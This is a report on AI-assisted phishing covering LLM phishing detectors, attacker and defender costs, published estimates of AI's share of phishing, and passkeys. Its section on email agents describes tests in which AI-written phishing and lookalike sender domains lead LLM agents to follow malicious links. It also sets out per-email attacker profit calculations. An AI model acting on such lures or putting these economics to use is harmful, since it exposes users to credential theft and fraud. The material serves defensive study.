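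Claude wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 15%. A detector with that rate would flag none of 18 legitimate emails about one time in twenty. If one email in a thousand is phishing, about 49% of the emails Claude flags would be phishing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 0.6% at a rate of 15%.

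The wording of the question also mattered. The team asked several models what each email was trying to achieve, then whether it was suspicious. The models generally detected much more phishing with the second question. Claude still flagged no legitimate emails in that smaller test, but Mistral began to flag many.

### How instructions change an email agent

Some companies now use LLMs as email agents, which read messages, draft replies and sometimes follow links without asking anyone. The developer gives the agent standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much these instructions affect security.

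Litvak gave 11 models the same 2,000 emails under ten system prompts, and each time the model had to decide whether to follow the email's link or block it. Half of the emails were phishing emails that Gemini 3 Flash had written around real phishing links, so the test measures detection of AI-written phishing. Litvak left out the largest models because they were slow and expensive for this work.

GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing with one system prompt and 97% with another. On average, models told to put security first missed 7% of the phishing but also blocked 57% of the legitimate mail. Models told to be efficient assistants missed 55% of the phishing and still blocked 26% of the legitimate mail. A developer who wants a fast and helpful assistant might choose such instructions, so failures like these can happen without an attacker tampering with the agent.

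Litvak then wrote more specific prompts, mainly instructing the model to compare the sender's domain with the domains in the links. For each model, the table compares the average over six general system prompts with the best specific prompt.

| Model | General: phishing detected | General: legitimate mail blocked | Specific: phishing detected | Specific: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
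| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 25.0% | 96.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 96.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 93.7% | 3.8% |

With general instructions, the models that detected the most phishing did so largely because they tended to flag any email, legitimate or not. Specific instructions nearly closed the gap between GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and GPT-5.2. If one email in a thousand were phishing, GPT-5.2 would still block about 21 legitimate emails for every phishing email it caught.

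The specific instructions would do worse on real mail, partly because Litvak picked the best set for each model using the same emails that produced the results. More importantly, 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test linked to the sender's own domain, whereas colleagues constantly send each other links to shared documents and video calls. Of 100 extra legitimate emails that linked to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast 89.

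The rule also fails when an attacker uses one lookalike domain for both the sender and the page. This was true of 73 of the phishing emails, and GPT-4o-mini detected only 30.1% of them, even with the specific instructions that had otherwise worked well. When models explained why they had let such an email through, 98% of the explanations were consistent with treating the matching domains as a sign of honesty. The models had followed their instructions correctly, but the attacker controlled both of the domains they compared. Claims inside domain names worked similarly in Chiba and colleagues' experiments.

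Better instructions recovered some of this loss, but on ten difficult emails even the best combination of model and instructions let most of the phishing through. Litvak concludes that agents probably need facts from outside the message, such as the age of the domain or a list of known threats. Registration records would still show that a domain is new, whatever the attacker writes in the email.

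### Telling AI writing from deceit

A filter could also try to detect whether an AI wrote the message. People did little better than chance at this in the Brigham Young pilot (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*).

In *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024), Eze and Shamir found that several methods could identify AI-written phishing with high accuracy, provided they were trained on AI-written emails. They warn that even a very accurate detector would delete some valid mail if it removed emails automatically.

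Even a perfect detector of AI writing would make a poor phishing filter. If every phishing email and one in five legitimate emails were AI-written, the detector would catch all the phishing but also flag 20% of the legitimate mail. If one email in a thousand were phishing, only about 0.5% of the flagged emails would be. If people wrote some of the phishing emails, the detector would miss those. As more people use AI for ordinary correspondence, false alarms would rise even if attackers changed nothing.

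The company that runs an LLM can see the request as well as the text, and a request for a fake password notice may reveal the user's intention before any email exists. Only three of the 18 defences that Chen and colleagues reviewed work at this stage. They can cover only services that screen their users' requests, so they would not have covered the models that wrote the personalised lures in Braunschweig, which ran on the researchers' own hardware.

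## How much real phishing uses AI?

Published estimates of the share of phishing that uses AI range from under 5% to 86%. Researchers infer AI use from the wording of the emails, from traces in their code, or from an attacker's account with an AI company. Each kind of evidence misses some uses of AI, and wording and code can also wrongly suggest that AI was used.

### How researchers estimate the share

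To judge from wording whether AI wrote malicious emails, researchers run a text classifier over a large collection of them. They can't check its results directly, because they don't know whether a person or AI wrote each email. According to *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), researchers from the security company Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago therefore assumed that people wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any earlier email that the classifier flags as AI-written then counts as a false positive.

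Knowing the false-positive rate, a researcher can correct the raw count. If the classifier flags a share f of today's emails, p of the human-written ones and d of the AI-written ones, the true AI share is:

s = (f − p) / (d − p)

Suppose the classifier flags 20% of today's emails, 2% of human-written ones and 80% of AI-written ones. The AI share is then about 23%. But if attackers have moved to newer models and the classifier now catches only 40% of AI text, the same 20% flag rate implies an AI share of about 47%. Testing on the old emails can't reveal this error, because they contain no AI text.

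A classifier can also overstate AI's role. An attacker who writes a lure and asks an LLM to translate or tidy it may end up with much the same text as one who has the LLM write everything. Phishers also copy genuine company notices, and some companies now write those with AI.

Hoxhunt's analysts look for traces of AI in the design and code of emails and phishing pages. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) lists signs such as hidden code comments reading "Main Content", coloured boxes with a thick left border, and emojis next to instructions. Baker and Cartier acknowledge that this method misses AI use that leaves no trace in the email or page, such as research on the target. It also misses attackers who delete the comments, and it would wrongly count a page copied from a genuine site that was built with AI.

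The most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which can read what a suspicious account asked their models to do. For example, Google has reported that hackers try to use its Gemini model in their attacks, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). These requests can't show whether anyone sent the output. Each company also sees only the accounts it notices on its own service, so this evidence consists of individual cases and can't show what share of all phishing uses AI.

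### The published figures

The highest estimates come from KnowBe4, which sells security training and email filtering. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* gives 82.6% in the 2025 edition and 85.8% in the 2026 edition.

| Source | Emails examined | What counted as AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4 | Phishing | Some use of AI | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing | "AI driven" | Six months to early 2026 | 85.8% |
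| Barracuda | Spam | Text that a classifier attributes to AI | April 2025 | 51% |
| Barracuda | Business email compromise | Text that a classifier attributes to AI | April 2025 | 14% |
| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that employees reported | Visible signs in the email or page | November 2025 | 4% |
| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that employees reported | Visible signs in the email or page | December 2025 | 56% |
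| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that employees reported | Visible signs in the email or page | January 2026 | 40% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone like a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. This is a kind of phishing, while much spam is only unwanted advertising, so the 14% for business email compromise is more relevant to phishing than the better-known 51% for spam. Barracuda's figures are also the only ones in the table based on a measured error rate. However, they are more than a year and a half old, and the share was rising when the data ended.

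### Where the 83% comes from

KnowBe4's first figure covers 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025. The report states that 82.6% of phishing emails "utilized AI", while the company's press release, KnowBe4 (2025), uses the looser phrase "exhibited some use of AI". Neither explains how KnowBe4 identified AI use.

KnowBe4's report found some use of AI in 73.8% of all phishing emails in 2024 and in 90.9% of polymorphic ones, which belong to campaigns of near-identical emails that differ in small details. These figures imply that AI was used in between 18% and 51% of the remaining emails. (The range is wide because the report says 76.4% of the year's phishing emails were polymorphic, while its monthly figures average 57%.) Its examples of polymorphic emails include subject lines ending in random letters and digits, which a simple program can add. If KnowBe4 took such variations as a sign of AI,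 its total includes many emails made without a language model.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote that "reportedly" over 80% of phishing emails from September 2024 to February 2025 used AI "to some extent" (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*). This is almost certainly KnowBe4's figure, since the dates match. The executive summary of *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella et al., 2025) applied it to all "observed social engineering activity worldwide", a much broader claim. KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* then quoted that sentence, so a reader could easily mistake one company's count for two independent findings.

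Chen and colleagues cite KnowBe4's figure as 82% of phishing emails incorporating LLMs, although KnowBe4 referred only to AI. The 83% repeated by Kaseya, another email security vendor, is probably the same number rounded up. ITPro reports that Kaseya took the figure from "industry research" and that it covers emails using AI content "in some way". But ITPro's *Email Security at an Inflection Point* (2026), which advertises Kaseya's report, presents the figure as a finding of that report and describes the emails as "containing AI-generated content".

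KnowBe4 has also defined its newer figure in more than one way. The company announced in April 2026 that 86% of phishing attacks were "AI driven". Two months later, KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) described the same 86% as attacks with "some level of AI assistance". The techniques that the report attributes to AI include addressing recipients by name, which mail-merge software has done for decades.

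KnowBe4's figure of 82.6% and Hoxhunt's figure of under 5% both cover January and February 2025, but they could both be accurate. KnowBe4 counted any use of AI in the emails its product analysed. Hoxhunt counted visible signs of AI in emails that had got past filters and that employees had reported. A lure that an LLM had only translated might count for KnowBe4 but not for Hoxhunt. Even so, if the two companies saw similar emails, about 19 in 20 of the AI-assisted ones must have shown no visible sign of AI. It seems more likely that KnowBe4's definition was very broad.

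### What happened in December 2025

Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* (2026) shows the AI-assisted share of phishing staying between 1% and 4%, then jumping from 4% in November to 56% in December, which the company publicised as a "14-fold surge". November's sample was smaller than the later ones, but its share was in line with earlier months, so the jump was probably real. The share peaked in December and fell to 40% in January. *AI Phishing Attacks* (Cartier, 2026), a Hoxhunt article updated in November 2026, still opens with the December figure.

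The AI share of phishing emails can jump without an increase in phishing. If attackers had kept sending their older emails and added AI-assisted ones, the total would have had to more than double in a month for the AI share to rise from 4% to 56%. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) shows no such increase. APWG counted 853,244 phishing attacks from October to December, 4% fewer than in the previous quarter. This is only a rough check because APWG counts sites and Hoxhunt counts emails, but it suggests that most of the new emails replaced old ones.

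The signs that Hoxhunt found also support this. The most common was a generic template, with the same kinds of buttons and boxes whichever company the email imitated. If a few popular phishing kits switched to AI-made templates, many criminals would have started sending AI-assisted email at once without changing anything themselves.

### What attackers use AI for

Attackers seem to use AI mostly to improve emails they would have sent anyway. In the Barracuda data, AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than human-written ones, but they conveyed no more urgency. Attackers also appeared to use AI to reword one message several ways and see which version did best. The study's lead author concluded in a Columbia Engineering article that attackers mainly use AI to improve quality "rather than altering attack strategies". Pyry Åvist, Hoxhunt's technology chief, told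 Expert Insights that AI "isn't creating completely new attacks yet" (*AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*, 2026).

Baker and Cartier describe the AI-assisted campaigns they observed as polished mass mailings rather than individual spear phishing at scale. They found automatic personalisation fairly common but poor. Some emails still contained the placeholder that the attacker's software should have replaced with the victim's details, and such mistakes did not become rarer during 2025. In the click-rate experiments, personalisation helped attackers a great deal and AI authorship alone hardly at all, so most attackers were apparently not yet getting the benefit measured there.

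### Which part of the attack AI did

Individual cases show more precisely where attackers used AI. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* describes the first case in the table below, which Microsoft detected in August 2025. The others come from KnowBe4's analysis of June 2026.

| Attack | What AI did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Password phishing against US organisations | Wrote the disguised code in an attached image file | Style of the code, such as long descriptive names |
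| Extortion email | Wrote or formatted the message | The model's introductory remark to its user, left in the email |
| Fake Microsoft 365 login page | Built the page | A hosting platform that builds sites from written instructions |
| Fake Google Cloud bill | Wrote the phishing page's scripts | Detailed comments explaining what the malicious code did |
| Fake Walmart reward | Wrote filler text that recipients couldn't see | Odd dialogue, with a placeholder left in it |

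The evidence varies in strength. A model's remark to its user is hard to explain without AI, but the one in the extortion email described a message "formatted and divided into sections", so the attacker may have written the threat and asked the model only to lay it out. In the Walmart case, KnowBe4 took the regular timing of an invented conversation as a sign of AI, but a person could just as well have made up the times, which are six, seven and eight minutes apart. The placeholder is also weak evidence, because ordinary mailing software uses placeholders too. In Microsoft's case, the company's own AI tool, Security Copilot, identified the signs of AI in the code.

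In most of these cases, AI did technical work that a phishing kit or a programmer could also have done. The fake Microsoft page may be the most important example, because the attacker needed only a free account and a text instruction. The page's address wasn't Microsoft's, so a reference-based detector such as Phishpedia could have caught it.

Coverage of EvilTokens, a phishing-as-a-service group, shows how easily a rise in phishing can be reported as a rise in AI phishing. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the security company Huntress measured a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing as a whole, comparing the first four months of 2026 with the second half of 2025. The headline of Fadilpašić's *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (2026) credits EvilTokens with the same increase, but in "AI-enabled attacks", and the summary adds that AI made personalisation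 possible on an unprecedented scale.

Device-code phishing abuses a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard, where the user approves the login by typing a short code on a second device. The attacker starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the code on the genuine site. The method needs neither AI nor a lookalike login page, and it can defeat some forms of two-factor authentication. Axios links the 1,380% rise to criminals automating whole attacks, not just the emails. AI may well have contributed, but the figure doesn't measure how much.

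### Have losses and breaches changed?

Rising cybercrime losses are weak evidence that AI has made phishing much more profitable. Losses reported to the FBI reached $16.6 billion in 2024, up 295% over five years according to ITPro, but ChatGPT was not available for roughly the first half of that period. The total also covers every kind of cybercrime, including fraud unrelated to phishing.

StorageNewsletter's *Kaseya Report Highlights Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that phishing accounted for 26% of cybercrime complaints to the FBI and that reported losses from business email compromise came to $2.8 billion, but it doesn't say which year these figures cover. APWG found that email fraud aimed at wire transfers rose by 136% in the last quarter of 2025, but its reports can't separate AI-written requests from others.

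A simple calculation shows why such totals can't isolate AI. Suppose a share s of phishing uses AI and each of those emails is k times as likely to succeed as an ordinary one. If the number of emails stays the same, successful attacks change by this factor:

1 + s(k − 1)

With Hoxhunt's 40% for January 2026 and the 1.8-fold gain from personalisation in Braunschweig, successful attacks would rise by 32%. The FBI's total grew by an average of 30% to 40% a year over the five-year period, so one more year of ordinary growth would look about the same. If AI only polishes the emails, k may be close to 1 and there would be little increase to detect. Victims also rarely know whether AI was used in the email that fooled them, so their complaints can't settle the question.

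Estimates of how many breaches start with phishing differ mainly in what they count. Baker and Cartier repeat an estimate of 80% to 95% from another company's report. Boutemeur and colleagues give about 60% for the EU from July 2024 to June 2025, but that figure includes phone scams and malicious advertising, and it counts attempted intrusions as well as confirmed ones. Only 27% of those phishing cases led to a confirmed intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of cases where attackers exploited a software flaw. Software flaws accounted for 21.3% of all cases, so out of every 100 cases, phishing led to about 16 confirmed intrusions and software flaws to about 15.

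The ranking also changes over time. KnowBe4 cites a report by Cisco Talos, a security research group, in which phishing overtook software flaws as the most common way attackers got in during the first quarter of 2026. Better phishing could explain this, but so could faster patching or a lull in newly discovered flaws. The outcome of the other 73% of ENISA's phishing cases is unclear or unknown.

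## Does AI lower the attacker's costs more than the defender's?

Personalisation raised click rates in the experiments, but most attackers still seem to do it badly. Whether more of them make the effort depends on what a personalised lure costs and earns. AI has cut the cost to a few cents. A defender can have an LLM check an email for less than a cent, but must also check the harmless mail and pay people to deal with the alerts.

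### An attacker's profit per hour

Heiding and colleagues estimated what an attacker would earn from each kind of email in their click-rate experiment:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × conversion rate × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money, and the payoff is the average amount each of those clicks brings in. The wage is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job, so a positive result means that phishing pays better than that job.

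For fully automated AI emails, the team assumed one minute of the attacker's time per email, a click rate of 53.8%, a conversion rate of 2.35%, a payoff of $136 and a cost of $0.05. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, this gives:

60 × (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.05) − $34.55 ≈ $66

Four of the five cents pay for the AI model. The fifth pays for the sending domain, because a cheap domain costs about $1 and filters tend to flag it after about 100 messages.

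The table gives the published profits per hour at the same conversion rate. The last column uses the global average wage of $2.25.

| Kind of email | Time per email | At the US wage | At the global average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scam | 15 minutes | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 30 minutes | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| AI with human corrections | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $7.40 | $39.70 |
| AI alone | 1 minute | $65.70 | $98.00 |

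The third row doesn't follow from the formula. At 4 minutes 24 seconds per email, or about 14 emails an hour, an attacker at the US wage would lose about $11 an hour. The published profit fits a rate of about 24 emails an hour. The team may have averaged the hourly rates of individual emails.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. Such ratios are unstable because the experts' profit is close to zero. AI alone earns 82 times as much as the experts in the last column, but 36 times as much at the highest conversion rate the team considered.

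### How much depends on the inputs

The 53.8% click rate comes from 26 people who had signed up to receive emails. In Braunschweig, 10.0% of the personalised AI emails that Czybik and colleagues sent got a click. This rate counts all emails sent, since the attacker also pays for those that never arrive. At 10.0%, the $66 profit becomes a loss of about $18 an hour at the US wage, so an attacker who could earn that wage would do better to take a job. At the global average wage, the attacker would still make a profit of about $14 an hour.

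The table also makes ordinary phishing look less profitable than it is. It counts 15 minutes for every generic email and 30 for every expert one, but in the experiment each of these was a single text sent to a whole group. An attacker who spends 15 minutes on a scam and sends it to 1,000 people spends less than a second on each. At the 4.1% click rate of the human generic email in Braunschweig, those 1,000 emails would earn about $120 after sending costs. Generic phishing therefore loses money in the model mainly because the model counts the full 15 minutes again for every recipient.

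The assumed minute of human time per AI email is also doubtful. At the US wage it costs $0.58, over eleven times as much as the AI and the domain together. The tool needs no human help with individual emails, and at a 10% click rate an attacker who spent less than 28 seconds on each email would earn more than the US wage. But the model leaves out the work that follows a click, such as using a stolen login. The 60 emails in the $66 example would bring 32 clicks, and if each click took two minutes to exploit, the profit would fall to about $14 an hour.

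The conversion rate is the weakest input. Heiding and colleagues borrowed three estimates from marketing: 0.6% for real estate, the median of 2.35%, and 7.9% for food and drink. The rate for phishing could be higher, because someone who has fallen for a lure may be easier to fool again, or lower, because they may see through the trick when the page asks for a password. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of identified visitors to phishing pages later suffered a fraudulent transaction, which is close to the highest of the three estimates. But their figure covers customers of one financial company, whose logins give direct access to money.

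Companies' own phishing simulations could help answer this question if they recorded more than clicks. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and its recommendation to measure how many people leak their credentials, as well as clicks.

The $136 payoff averages worthless passwords with diverted company payments, and the model assumes that people who click easily are worth as much to an attacker as anyone else. It also leaves out the risk of prison, which, according to Murphy and Stone, probably deters more attacks than a purely economic calculation would predict.

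There is also reason to doubt the highest profit estimates. If AI phishing really paid about $100 an hour, or 45 times the global average wage, many more people would presumably do it. Yet APWG counted slightly fewer phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Either few criminals have such tools, or the tools earn much less than the model predicts.

### How many targets an attacker needs

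An attacker first has to build or buy the tool. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. Dividing this by the profit per email gives the number of people an attacker must target to break even. The first column below shows Heiding and colleagues' results at the global average wage, and the second uses the Braunschweig click rate.

| Conversion rate | Break-even at a 53.8% click rate | Break-even at a 10% click rate |
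|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 people | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 people | about 69,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 people | never |

The team also writes that AI becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. The break-even point seems higher based on the team's own inputs. AI saves about $1.04 per email compared with an expert paid the global average wage, so recovering the cost of the tool would take about 15,500 emails.

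These thresholds may not hold attackers back for long. They are proportional to the development cost, and a programmer with today's coding tools could probably do the work in far less than 260 hours. Criminals who rent out phishing kits could also spread the cost over many customers.

### What a click costs

The model's profit estimates depend on a guess about the conversion rate, but the cost of getting a click doesn't. In Braunschweig, a rented graphics processor took 50.5 hours, at about $2 an hour, to produce 4,010 personalised emails. Including $20 for web searches, the total cost was about $120, or $0.03 per email. Each email took 45 seconds, compared with seven minutes for the human expert.

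The table adds one cent for sending and uses click rates among delivered emails. It counts the time spent writing a generic email as free, because the same text goes to thousands of people.

| Email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a human | $0.01 | 4.1% | $0.24 |
| Spear phishing by an LLM | $0.04 | 10.4% | $0.39 |
| Spear phishing by the expert, at the global average wage | $0.27 | 24.2% | $1.12 |
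| Spear phishing by the expert, at the US wage | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.67 |

AI makes spear phishing much cheaper, but a click still costs more than with generic phishing. An attacker who switches from generic emails to personalised AI emails pays three cents more per email and gets about six more clicks per hundred emails, so each extra click costs about $0.48. If the comparison is instead with generic emails sent to similar people, who clicked on 5.9% of them, each extra click costs about $0.66.

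Whether the extra clicks are worth buying depends on how many addresses the attacker has. A click earns $3.20 at the model's median conversion rate and $0.82 even at the lowest, so an attacker targeting one company makes more money by personalising. An attacker with millions of addresses gets 4.1 clicks per dollar from generic email and 2.6 from AI spear phishing, so they make more by sending more generic email. This may be one reason why so much AI-assisted phishing is still mass mailing.

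If filters flagged a sending domain after 10 messages instead of 100, sending would cost ten cents per email, and a click would cost about $2.43 with generic email and $1.25 with AI spear phishing. Personalising becomes cheaper once sending costs more than about two to four cents per email, depending on the generic click rate used. Faster detection of new domains would make all phishing more expensive, but it would also give mass mailers a reason to personalise.

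### What screening costs

Heiding and colleagues assumed that an LLM checking an email for phishing would read 287 tokens (short pieces of text), including its instructions, and write about 300 for its reasoning and answer. At 2025 prices, checking 1,000 emails would cost $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus.

Most of that cost is for the model's output, so a model that gave only a verdict would be much cheaper, though perhaps less accurate. Real emails are often longer than the team assumed. If the input were ten times as long, GPT-5 would cost about $6.60 per 1,000 emails.

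Suppose ExampleCorp has 1,000 employees who each receive 50 emails on each of 250 working days. Checking all 12.5 million emails with an LLM would cost between $42,000 and $112,000 a year, while an attacker could send every employee a personalised lure for $40. The comparison is a little unfair, since the company's spending protects it against every attacker. ExampleCorp could also use an ordinary filter for the easy cases and pay for an LLM only on the doubtful ones.

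Heiding and colleagues consider screening worthwhile if:

share of mail that is phishing × detection rate × expected loss per phishing email > cost of screening one email

At the lowest conversion rate, they calculate that Claude Opus pays for itself if at least 1.12% of mail is phishing, and they cite an estimate that about 1% is. But their inputs give 1.12% only if people click on every phishing email. With their own 54% click rate, the threshold would be about 2.1%, and with the 10% rate from Braunschweig, it would be about 11%.

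Another assumption errs in the opposite direction. The team sets the defender's loss equal to the attacker's gain, $136 per successful attack, but a company that loses a password may also have to notify customers, pay fines and rebuild its systems. If the company lost ten times what the attacker earned, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its value.

### The cost of false alarms and staff time

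The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can cost more than running the model. According to Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026), the IT and security staff who handle phishing cost their employers an average of $71.15 an hour, so a five-minute check costs about $5.93. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an LLM raises one false alarm per 1,000 emails, and checking it costs more than the $3.36 needed to run GPT-5 on all 1,000. ExampleCorp would pay about $74,000 a year to check false alarms at that rate, and ten times as much at 1%.

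If one of those 1,000 emails is phishing, the company pays about $9.30 to catch it. At a 10% click rate, catching it is worth the money only if the average click would cost the company more than about $90. A click may well cost that much at a firm where one stolen password gives access to the internal network, but probably not in most private inboxes.

Staff time is the one defensive cost with figures from before and after ChatGPT. Osterman Research surveyed organisations in 2022 and again in 2025.

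| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with one phishing email | 27.5 minutes | 23.2 minutes |
| Staff cost per phishing email | $31.32 | $27.51 |
| Share of working hours spent on phishing | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| Yearly cost per person | $45,726 | $51,948 |

Osterman Research attributes the faster handling to AI-powered defences and the longer hours to AI-powered attacks. Together, the figures imply that each person dealt with about 29% more phishing emails in 2025 than in 2022, or roughly 9% more each year. That increase is noticeable, but far smaller than the exponential growth that the report says some organisations face.

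The survey can't show that AI caused either change, because it doesn't compare organisations with and without AI tools. It is also small, with 128 respondents at organisations of 1,000 to 5,000 employees, according to IRONSCALES, the email security company that commissioned it. IRONSCALES presents the $51,948 as the cost "per security analyst", but about 97% of the respondents were managers or team leaders, who earn more than most analysts.

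### Who adopts AI first

Heiding and colleagues expect attackers to benefit first, even though their tests showed that LLMs can detect phishing well. An attacker can start as soon as the tool works and test new versions on real victims, while a company has to change its systems and policies and persuade employees to trust the result. Lohn also counts defenders' bureaucracy and need for reliability among the attacker's advantages. Mistakes can hurt defenders more, since a bad lure costs an attacker four cents, but a filter that deletes a customer's order may lose the company that customer.

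The record so far is less one-sided. Hoxhunt's analysts saw visible signs of AI in no more than 4% of phishing emails until November 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. By one measure, defenders adopted AI quickly. In an August 2023 survey by Osterman Research, nine in ten organisations said they had added an AI-powered email security product to what their email provider offered. But marketers use "AI-powered" loosely, and some of the attackers' use of AI leaves no visible signs.

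Averages also hide the organisations that adopt nothing, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations". These firms rely on old software, employ too few security staff and put off basic precautions. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Trailing-edge firms tend to increase spending only after an attack. They also rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, so they have less reason to prevent one.

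Until now, many of these firms were safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. At the costs per email in Braunschweig, an expert writing by hand needs an expected return of at least $4.04 per email to match the US wage, or $0.27 to match the global average wage. With an LLM, $0.04 is enough. The drop is therefore larger for attackers in rich countries than for those who could already hire cheap labour. A lower threshold would fit APWG's finding that half of the brands phishers imitated in the second quarter of 2026 suffered five attacks or fewer.

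Murphy and Stone wrote mainly about software flaws, which each company has to patch for itself. Mail filtering is easier to share, because a small firm whose email runs on a large provider's servers gets a better filter without doing anything. The gap is likely to be wider for protections that each organisation must switch on. In a survey reported in Sataua's *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (2026), nearly a quarter of security professionals said that multi-factor login, which asks for more than a password, was optional at their company. Most respondents considered their company secure, yet 44% said that an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year. They may not have known how many of those attacks involved AI.

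### What happens as both sides spend more

If AI becomes cheap for everyone, attackers and defenders will both do more of what they do now. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this situation for software flaws. Suppose a system has N undiscovered flaws, and that the attacker's effort would find A of them and the defender's effort D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is:

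min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has 10 flaws and an attacker and a defender with equal effort each find two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. More effort helps the attacker at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but it helps the defender once the defender has found most of them. The supply of lures has no such limit, so more spending on phishing by both sides may never start to favour the defender.

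Another of Garfinkel and Dafoe's results may apply better to phishing. The defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that automated tools might make discoveries more alike. Similarly, attackers who all use the same few models and kits will produce similar emails and pages, so a detector that learns to recognise one campaign may catch many others. The generic templates that Hoxhunt's analysts found in AI-assisted phishing are some evidence for this, although the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested did much better on some models' writing than on others'.

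A defender who can't anticipate every lure can also choose to protect something that exists in a known, limited number, such as a company's accounts. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one along half of it, because an invader will go through the gap. Similarly, if a login protection covers half of a company's accounts, an attacker who can easily produce personalised lures can concentrate on the other half.

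## Which defences work even when the lure is convincing?

Login protections that rely on people noticing a fake page get weaker as lures improve. Passkeys and hardware security keys avoid this problem because the browser checks the domain for the user. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. A hardware security key is a small device that stores such keys and connects to a computer or phone.

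### How a passkey login works

When a customer sets up a passkey at `example.com`, their device creates two matching keys. It sends the public key to ExampleCorp, keeps the private key and records that the pair belongs to `example.com`. A later login has five steps:

1. ExampleCorp's site sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that the site uses only once.
2. The browser checks which domain the page is on, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that domain.
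3. The customer unlocks the key with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the page's address with the private key. The result is a number that nobody could produce without that key.
5. ExampleCorp uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

Suppose a lure brings the customer to a perfect copy of the site at `example-login.test`. The device has no passkey for that domain, so it signs nothing. The attacker could fetch a real challenge from ExampleCorp and ask the browser for a signature that is valid at `example.com`, but the browser refuses because the page is on another domain. A homograph domain fails for the same reason, since the browser compares characters, not their shapes. Breaking into ExampleCorp's servers wouldn't help the attacker either, because the private key is on the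 customer's device, as Muncaster (2026) explains in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*.

A one-time code is the same six digits wherever the customer types it. A fake page can collect the password and the code, and the attacker's server can pass both to the real site before the code expires. The real site can't detect that the customer typed them somewhere else. Push notifications have a similar weakness, because a customer who believes they are logging in may approve a login that the attacker started.

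### Where passkeys don't help

Most sites that offer passkeys also keep an older way to log in. If ExampleCorp still accepts passwords, the page at `example-login.test` can show only a password box, and a customer who has used both may not find that odd.

Every service needs a way to restore access when people lose their phones, so an attacker can also try to deceive whoever handles account recovery. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices through an online account, which then needs strong protection too.

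A passkey also can't protect a customer who logs in to the genuine site and approves something harmful there. Device-code phishing, the method behind EvilTokens, works this way. The domain is correct, so the browser's domain check passes.

Some phishing never involves a login, as when an employee pays a fake invoice or runs a harmful attachment. A company can guard against payment fraud by having a second person confirm any change of bank details by calling a number already on file. This works however well the email is written, but only if staff follow the rule even when a message claims to be urgent.

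### How many people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops the passkey standard, estimates that people now use 5 billion passkeys. In April 2026 it commissioned surveys in ten countries of 11,000 consumers and 1,400 managers at organisations with at least 500 employees. The table compares results from the Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* with Muncaster's figures from Dashlane, a password manager.

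| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Consumers who have set up at least one passkey | 75% |
| Consumers who use passkeys most of the time or whenever possible | 49% |
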